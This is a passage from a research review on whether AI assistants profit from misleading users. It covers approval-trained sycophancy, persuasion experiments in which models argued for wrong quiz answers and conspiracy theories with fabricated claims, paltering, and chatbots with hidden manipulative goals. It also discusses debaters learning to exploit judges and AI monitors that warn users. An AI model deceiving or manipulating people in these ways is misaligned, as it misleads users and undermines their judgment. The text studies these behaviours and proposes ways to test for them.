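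They may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy, since the instructions changed both, and the researchers measured accuracy on other tasks. People also didn't like the extremely agreeable version any more than the ordinary one, so a developer seeking approval would have had little reason to make the model more sycophantic. When another 198 people used the versions to improve their emails, Naveed and Fain found no reliable difference in the quality of the final drafts.

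In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that a person might form false beliefs, hand over a value judgement, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. But people who seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written, gave far fewer and often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't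 me".

The researchers couldn't compare these ratings with how the same people would have rated a better answer, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. But the split makes sense, because a person who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while one who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the conversation helped.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would reward such answers. They took a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts. The replies it picked were about as likely to have these problems as replies picked without it. Training reward can therefore differ from raw user approval, so an evaluator who has only the users' ratings doesn't know what the model gained.

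### Is approval usually a fair guide?

Users' approval is often a good sign that a response served them. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can tell whether a program runs or a recipe works, and a company that ignored their ratings would probably build a worse assistant. When Chandna and colleagues let the model read the whole story, training on a scorer based on people's preferences made it more accurate. In the Kindle experiment, most readers who had kept their books also stood by that choice after learning about the sponsorship.

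Training that rewards approval can still produce a harmful assistant when approval matches benefit for most users, because it pushes the assistant to exploit the exceptions. Suppose 980 of an assistant's 1,000 users approve only of good advice, and the other 20 approve only of advice that harms them. An assistant that advises everyone well gets 980 thumbs-ups, while one that advises the 980 well and harms the other 20 gets 1,000. The harmful assistant gets the higher reward even though approval matches benefit for 98% of users.

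Approval is least reliable when users can't check an answer or when the harm comes later. Asking users again later should help with delayed harm. It helps less with false beliefs that users never discover, and those users may keep rating the assistant highly for years.

### When a gain depends on misleading the user

A gap between approval and benefit doesn't by itself show deception. People might prefer a polite assistant to a more accurate one while knowing exactly what they are giving up. To show that a gain in approval depends on misleading users, a researcher would have to find that it disappears when they know the facts.

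At *x* = 1/3, the shopping assistant earns 0.6 per session. If its user could see which products were poor, she would buy only the good ones and it would earn 0.4, so a third of its income depends on her ignorance. That share is 60% at *x* = 1 and zero at *x* = 0. The researcher should tell the user only what the assistant knew, so that honest mistakes don't count as deception. The same calculation works for thumbs-ups, and for each possible sender separately.

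The booking assistant fits this description well, since its lies earned good ratings only because users couldn't see the error. The marketplace chatbot comes close, because feedback that accounted for later outcomes removed the reward for false claims. Both experiments used simulated users. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model on ratings from real people, giving only one group of raters the facts the model had. If false claims became more common only in the copy whose raters lacked those facts, the researcher could say that training had rewarded it for misleading them.

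## Does misleading people cost an AI persuader anything?

Rewarding an AI system in training for changing people's minds also favors accuracy if false claims are less persuasive than true ones, even when nobody penalizes the system for misleading people. If false claims are just as persuasive, nothing in the conversation gives the system a reason to be accurate.

Many experiments that seem to answer this question only test whether factual claims persuade people. If an AI sells a blender by making factual claims about it, the AI may have invented them. Even if they are all true, it may have left out that the motor burns out within a year, and then the buyer understands the blender less accurately than she did before.

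### Facts persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

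The researchers told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

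Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments on voters, which *Nature* published in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports much larger effects among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, about 10 points for voters who had opposed the model's candidate. The model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

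A model that can't use facts has little left to include in its arguments, so this last result shows that people respond to what sounds like evidence, but not whether the evidence has to be true.

### More persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

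The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, and 78% of the time otherwise. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose open models' replies. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

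Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear about 16 true claims and 7 false ones, compared with about 5 true claims and 1 false one in an average conversation.

False claims may not be what persuades people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both studies, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce 20 facts in nine minutes may run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information,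 and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Even if false claims are a by-product of trying to say a lot, that still weakens the hope that persuasion will keep AI honest. Rewarding persuasion would then reward long lists of claims, and the model would apparently face no penalty for including false ones.

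The voter experiments leave it unclear whether inaccuracy makes an AI model less persuasive. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the United States, the pro-Trump model was also less persuasive, but this may have had nothing to do with its inaccuracy, because the two American models defended different candidates and had to persuade different voters. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the inaccuracies appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

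### Arguing for a wrong answer

Questions with a right answer give a better test than policy questions, where people can disagree without either side being wrong and there are usually true things to say for both. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person whose pay depended on persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

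| | Correct answers | Change from working alone (70.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person arguing for the right answer** | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| **Claude arguing for the right answer** | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| **Person arguing for the wrong answer** | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| **Claude arguing for the wrong answer** | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Claude was better than paid humans at both informing and misleading people. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

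In the table, Claude's false arguments moved people slightly more than its true ones. But most people would have answered correctly on their own, so the false arguments had more people to win over. On balance, Claude converted about 41% of those who would otherwise have been wrong and about 22% of those who would otherwise have been right. By that measure, it was less persuasive when it argued for the wrong answer.

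Data from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, allow a similar comparison. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then discussed them with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. When the adviser argued against someone's first answer, it changed that person's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong.

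These gaps may come from the listeners rather than the arguments. People who start with the right answer often know something that supports it, so they are harder to persuade otherwise, however good the opposing argument is. To find out whether false arguments are inherently weaker, researchers need to test people who could be persuaded of either answer.

### Arguing for conspiracies

Thomas Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It was unclear whether this worked because the model was arguing for the truth. To test this, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories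 false.

The table shows the first three of their four experiments. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and participants in the first experiment started at about 55.

| | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with its safeguards removed** | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| **Ordinary GPT-4o** | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
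| **GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims** | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive when it argued for and against conspiracy theories, although it made far more false claims when it argued for them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour. The truth did have one advantage in producing very large changes of belief. Sixteen per cent of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour.

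In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the model to be accurate. This did not detectably reduce its effect when it argued against conspiracies, but it lost most of its effect when it argued for them. Part of the loss came from conversations in which the model presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it kept arguing for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. The instruction may also have made the model sound more cautious, so the lack of falsehoods may not explain the whole difference.

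This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication didn't help. A likely explanation is that a model can find plenty of true support for most political positions, so it has little need to make things up. There is much less true support for the idea that the government controls people with chemtrails. Honesty would then make an AI less persuasive only when it has a bad case.

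### A smaller gain is still a gain

The shopping assistant has a weak case when it recommends a poor product. Suppose that, as with the COVID-19 adviser, it convinces 75% of users when it truthfully recommends a good product but only 51% when it falsely recommends a poor one. The false recommendation still earns an average of 0.51 commissions per user, while saying nothing earns none. On the fourth view, honesty requires a false claim to cost the assistant more than it earns, and a lower success rate only reduces the earnings.

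It does matter if the assistant has a good product to offer instead. If the commissions were equal, the assistant would recommend the good product because it would make more sales that way. The maker of the poor product would have to pay about one and a half times as much commission to change that.

Falsehood may hurt a persuader more when it needs people to pass its message on. In their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory, which was not actually posted, and say how likely they would be to share it. After participants talked to an AI that argued against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory raised public support by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases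 was statistically reliable. People may be more careful when their reputations are at stake. This would matter to a political campaign that depends on sharing, but not to a shopping assistant that only needs one person to buy a product.

The same experiment compared four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Judging by the other three, GPT-5.2 could have persuaded people by lying, so its accuracy presumably came from OpenAI's training and not from any penalty for lying in the conversation.

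Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though its share of false claims was about half theirs. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the idea that an AI needs some falsehoods to defend a false theory and gains little from adding more. Similarly, in the Google DeepMind experiments, a model that used manipulative cues more often wasn't consistently more persuasive.

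### True claims that leave people worse informed

Checking each claim doesn't show whether someone ends up better informed. In Costello and colleagues' first two conspiracy experiments, belief in a theory still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims for it were most accurate. The model could quote suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims that together implied a false one. Psychologists call this paltering. The shopping assistant did the same when it mentioned a poor product's five-star reviews and left out the one-star ones.

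Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when a speaker selects facts to support a case. Lawyers and campaigners routinely select facts this way, and their listeners usually know to expect it. On another view, the test is whether the listener's beliefs become more accurate, which few persuasion experiments measure.

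The political experiments measured attitudes, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they thought they had learned, and models were more persuasive when people reported learning more. But a person who has heard 16 true claims and 7 false ones, all for the same side, may well feel that she has learned a lot. To find out whether she has, a researcher would have to test her on the other side's strongest facts too.

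Liu and colleagues' quiz measures accuracy, but it doesn't separate true claims from false ones. So nobody has yet cleanly measured how far an AI can mislead people with true statements alone. The third conspiracy experiment comes closest because it instructed the model to be accurate, but about 6% of that model's claims supporting the conspiracy theories were still false.

### Giving the persuader an opponent

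A false claim could hurt an AI persuader's case more if someone else were there to expose it. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants heard an AI argue for a theory, and then a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment, so the first AI would have done better to say nothing. But the researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and ordinary users rarely get such a notice.

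In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so lying should become risky.

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results on whether debate helps judges. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of it may come from debaters supplying evidence rather than exposing lies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment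 in which judges heard from only one adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate because the advisers were wrong half the time.

Later experiments tested people who had their own opinions. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, and compared 448 debates with 448 conversations with the single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61% before, 60% after). People with mainstream views gave up a right answer after 23% of conversations with the single adviser and 9% of debates. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods was small and could be due to chance.

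In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. That gain is large, but judges were choosing between two answers, so they went from below chance to only somewhat above it. A single adviser didn't help; accuracy was 51% before and 49% after. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy went from 46% to 65%.

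Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. This matters because people are slow and expensive, so companies would probably use AI judges for most training.

### Does debate make honesty pay?

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. assigned each debater a side, so their results measure how often judges see through a false case, not whether a debater would avoid making one. But they suggest how debate could change a persuader's incentives. A shopping assistant gains only if the user decides to buy. A debater that can choose its side and is rewarded only for winning can gain from either conclusion. If judges pick the true answer 58% of the time, the debater wins more often by arguing for it, so even a modest advantage for truth gives it a reason to be honest.

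A commission could undo this if the debater earned it on top of the prize whenever it won with the false answer. The debater would win 42% of the time with the false answer and 58% with the true one, so lying would earn more on average only if the commission exceeded about 38% of the prize.

AI debaters may also be worse at defending what they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when arguing for positions that matched the models' own earlier answers. But their arguments for positions they had disagreed with got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons, particularly for clarity and relevance.

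Researchers have begun to train models by debate. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can get a lie penalised only if the judge believes the rebuttal, and a debater that has learned the judge's weaknesses may be able to prevent that.

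### What would settle the question

None of these experiments randomly varied the truth of the claims while keeping everything else the same. A better experiment would use questions with known answers and people who think both answers equally likely. An AI would argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In each case, some people would hear only true claims and others would hear some invented ones, with the same number of claims, length and confident tone. If the invented claims persuaded fewer people, falsehood itself would make an AI less persuasive. If they worked equally well for the wrong answer, truth's advantage in the quizzes probably came from what people already knew. The researchers should also test everyone on important facts the AI left out, to see how selected truths affect people's understanding.

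That would still not show what a model learns, because lying can be worthwhile even when it works less often. Researchers could train several copies of one model to persuade people of assigned answers, half of them wrong. One copy would work alone, another would face an opponent able to look up its claims, and a third would face the same opponent but could choose which answer to defend. If the share of false claims rose in the first copy and fell in the second, exposure alone would be enough to discourage lying. If it fell only in the third, an opponent would help only when the persuader is free to choose a side, which an assistant working on commission can't do.

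## Do people learn to discount an AI that misleads them?

An AI that misleads people may lose little during a conversation but more later, if they stop believing it. Under the third view, the test of a signal is whether it would survive once receivers had adapted, and this test protects receivers only if they do adapt.

### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it always defended the right answer for some students and the wrong answer for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation,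 while others never did.

The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Student unsure, told the correct answers** | 95% | 61% |
| **Student unsure, not told** | 90% | 89% |
| **Student confident and right, told the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Student confident and right, not told** | 38% | 48% |

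Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference in the last row could be chance). Feedback helped a great deal, but 61% of the unsure students still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times, compared with about 40% if they had guessed. They had no money at stake, and people might be more careful with their savings.

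The students without feedback had some sense of when the adviser was wrong. In the first two experiments combined, on the first question, before the adviser had any record, it won over 84% of the students it disagreed with when it defended the truth and 57% when it defended a wrong answer. But resisting a false argument early on did not make students trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

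The results are more hopeful in a quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, where people earned money for correct answers. Claude began about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came when it defended wrong answers. People's agreement with those fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while their agreement with its right answers barely changed. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they agreed with it 60.5% of the time on later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Well-informed people are more likely to reject falsehoods, which could explain some of that gap, but people who rejected a human's false argument showed no similar drop.

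People also seem to give more weight to an AI's record than to a person's. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people received feedback throughout, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people trusted the AI much more from the start. On the first question, human advisers persuaded 50% of the people they disagreed with and the AI persuaded 83%, so the AI had more trust to lose than to gain.

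*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) also found that an adviser's visible errors lowered people's trust in it and their willingness to use it again. Adding an AI to help correct the errors did not significantly change these effects.

Even people who notice errors may misjudge their cause. When Jones and colleagues asked students about the adviser that had always been wrong, the students rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations. The two call for different responses. A shopping assistant that makes random mistakes will sometimes miss a good product, while one that earns a commission will err towards a sale. A user who takes this bias for random error might give the assistant another chance to sell by asking it to check its answer.

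### Labels and disclosed goals

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

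Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labelled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after people read the argument.

Disclosing what the AI is trying to do reduces its influence much more than labelling it as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the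 position it would defend and the order to conceal its purpose.

At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, which is probably why the label failed. The instructions gave people information they could not easily have worked out, though the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's goal from the effect of learning that the chatbot was hiding it.

By contrast, warnings and "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the Kindle experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The readers learned which books the model would promote but did not see its instructions. They also had less reason to resist, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

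Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people discounted the chatbot's false claims more than its true ones, so the smaller effect does not necessarily show better judgment. If people believed everything half as much, a dishonest campaign would have misled them less, but an honest one would also have informed them less. The disclosure might also have less effect once people had seen it many times.

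### Warnings and training

Most people don't spot manipulation on their own. When Salvi and colleagues' model openly tried to persuade readers, only 22% said they had noticed any bias, although those who did could usually name a promoted book. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or used other manipulative tactics. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones.

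Some participants had help from a second AI that watched the conversation. People without it followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those it warned as a tactic occurred followed 53.7%. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. Warnings that required a written response also had no significant effect, perhaps because the extra work was distracting. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

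Training has worked better in other settings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. It found that teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance made them better at telling reliable from unreliable information, without making them distrust everything. But those experiments mostly used fixed material such as social media posts. In a long conversation, people have to recognise a tactic among many helpful replies while thinking about something else.

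*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of a warning. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. From the third reply on, about half of the participants saw tags on manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it. The beliefs of those who saw the tags moved 3.3 points towards the model's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

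The software took those warnings from the manipulator's own plan, so no outside party could have given them. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more than expected by chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows how much a nearly perfect warning could help, but it doesn't show how anyone would produce one.

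### Are people harder to fool than this suggests?

In *Epistemic vigilance* (2010), Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Their reasoning resembles the biologists' explanation of why animals keep listening. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and this would harm them if they were easy to mislead. So they must be able to judge whom and what to believe, at least well enough to benefit from listening on average. They weigh a speaker's competence and honesty, and check whether a claim fits what they already know.

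Hugo Mercier, who thinks people are hard to fool, develops this view. If he is right, experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot may exaggerate the danger, because people have no time to learn how much to trust it.

Some of the evidence supports him. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that people who were right gave in to a false argument 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. So knowledge does protect people, but they usually ask an AI about things they don't know. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

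The main reply is that people need evidence about a speaker to be vigilant, and AI text gives them little. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus compares chatbots with more familiar sources and argues that they pose a new problem for anyone deciding whether to believe them. A buyer knows that a car dealer wants a sale and may be able to ask his previous customers about him. Someone reading an AI's answer sees fluent prose, which Maynard would call an "honest non-signal", and usually can't tell who gains if she believes it.

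This reply is compatible with most of what Sperber and colleagues claim. Human vigilance seems to work reasonably well when people have information about an adviser's reliability or aims. People became more careful when they learned the correct answers, which showed how reliable the adviser was, and when they read the chatbot's instructions, which revealed its aims. They did not become more careful after learning only that the speaker was an AI.

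More suspicion isn't always better. Kubsch describes good vigilance as calibrated, since people can be too suspicious as well as too trusting. A user who ignores an honest shopping assistant loses the full value of its advice, which is 4 per session.

### How many purchases does it take?

Suppose a user is 90% sure that her shopping assistant recommends only a tenth of poor products (*x* = 0.1), but suspects that it may recommend all of them. If her suspicion is correct and she judges the assistant only by how her purchases turn out, she will need about four purchases before she considers the two possibilities equally likely. If she instead suspects, correctly, that it recommends a third of poor products, she will need about 16.

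Someone who buys groceries every week could learn to discount a misleading assistant in one to four months, but someone who chooses a broadband contract every two years would need eight to 32 years. Moderate dishonesty is harder to detect than blatant dishonesty, so an assistant that misleads its users only moderately can keep their trust for longer.

These figures assume that she can tell at once whether a purchase was good. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes often take time to appear, as with diet or investment advice, or have several causes. A person who follows an AI's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad. Some questions, such as those about history or politics, may never have a settled answer. People who rely on an AI in these areas could be like the students who never learned the answers, however often they use it.

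### Letting someone else adapt

People can pool their experience of choices that each of them rarely makes. If 16 people each buy one mattress, a reviewer who collects their results has as much evidence as one person would get in a lifetime. Reviewers can also ask an assistant about products whose quality they already know, so they don't have to wait to find out whether its advice was good. But they need to test the same version that customers use, and an assistant that adapts to each person may, like the chatbot therapist, treat a gullible customer worse than it treats the reviewer.

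Regulators can demand information that customers can't get for themselves. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. That kind of disclosure made no difference to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants. The EU's rules on political advertising go further and require advertisers to name the sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest similar rules for persuasive chatbots, with binding disclosures that can be audited, since a company could misreport its chatbot's purpose. An audit would also have to cover training, because an assistant that learned to favour certain products when training rewarded sales may have no written instruction to disclose.

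A user's own AI could monitor every conversation without its attention lapsing and warn the user about manipulation, and the animated dog shows that such warnings can change what people do. But current models have their own weaknesses at this task. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025) found that models allowed for speakers' motives fairly well in simple test cases. They did much worse when judging products from 300 sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos, partly because they failed to take the speaker's incentives into account. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models and found that they could recognise fabricated statistics in isolation, yet treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model noted the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway.

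A guard that only reads the conversation therefore has much the same difficulty as the user. It might do better if it recorded what an assistant recommended and how each purchase turned out, then compared those records with other users' records. That would give it the feedback the students needed, but someone would still have to report the bad purchases, and the company behind the guard would have to earn no commission of its own.

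## How each criterion could be turned into a test

A company can test whether its shopping assistant misleads people without waiting for customers to report bad purchases. It can recruit people to make choices whose results it already knows, and it can ask the model the same question a thousand times while changing one detail. Researchers have published parts of these tests, mostly without the biologists' criteria in mind.

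### Are people better off with the advice?

To measure the receiver's payoff, an evaluator needs decisions with known right answers, payments that depend on choosing correctly, and participants randomly assigned to three groups. The first group decides alone. The second gets advice from the model as customers would encounter it. The third gets honest advice from the same model, with the same information but no commission. The first and third groups provide the two baselines from the first view, ignoring the assistant and hearing an honest one.

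Most published experiments leave out one of these groups. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline to answer without losing money. Without the AI, they declined 21% of the time and were right 33% of the time. With it, they declined 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time, so access to the AI lost them roughly 4 or 5 cents a question. A quiz that forced everyone to answer would have missed part of the harm, because some of the people the AI misled would otherwise have said they didn't know.

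That experiment had no honest adviser. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included one, but had no group without advice. Its 233 participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI. In the financial scenarios, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases when the AI tried to help them, and in 5.3% when it had a hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, they moved towards a harmful option in 12.8% of cases when the AI tried to help them, and in 42.3% when it had a hidden aim.

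The quiz in which Claude argued for right or wrong answers had all three groups, but the researchers chose which answer Claude defended. An evaluation of a real assistant should let the model choose, because that choice is what the evaluation is testing. A test that has all three groups and lets the model choose its advice is still a proposal.

The choice of questions can invalidate such a test. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used questions their model would get wrong, so their results show how bad advice affects people, but not how often people get it. To estimate the harm from a real assistant, an evaluator would have to use a sample of the questions its users ask.

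Payoffs also vary a lot by chance. At *x* = 1/3, the shopping assistant's user averages 2 per session, compared with 4 with honest advice. If each participant had one session with a randomly drawn product, an evaluator would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. At *x* = 0.05, the averages are 3.7 and 4, so she would need about 4,600 in each group.

### Are their beliefs more accurate?

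To test the false-belief criterion, the evaluator asks people before and after the advice how likely they think a product is to be good, then compares both answers with the truth. The same three groups work here, and the squared error from the Brier score is a suitable measure.

People need a reason to answer carefully. If an evaluator pays them less the larger their squared error, they do best by reporting what they really think. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) used a refinement in which the report determines the chance of winning a fixed $6 bonus, so that people who dislike risk have no reason to distort their answers. Its participants spent 160 rounds judging whether people in photographs were over 21, with recommendations from an "AI Assistant".

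The study of film questions shows why belief is worth measuring separately from choice. In the version without money at stake, people who had no AI reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time. People with access to the AI reported 76 and were right 10% of the time. Access to the AI made people less accurate and much more overconfident.

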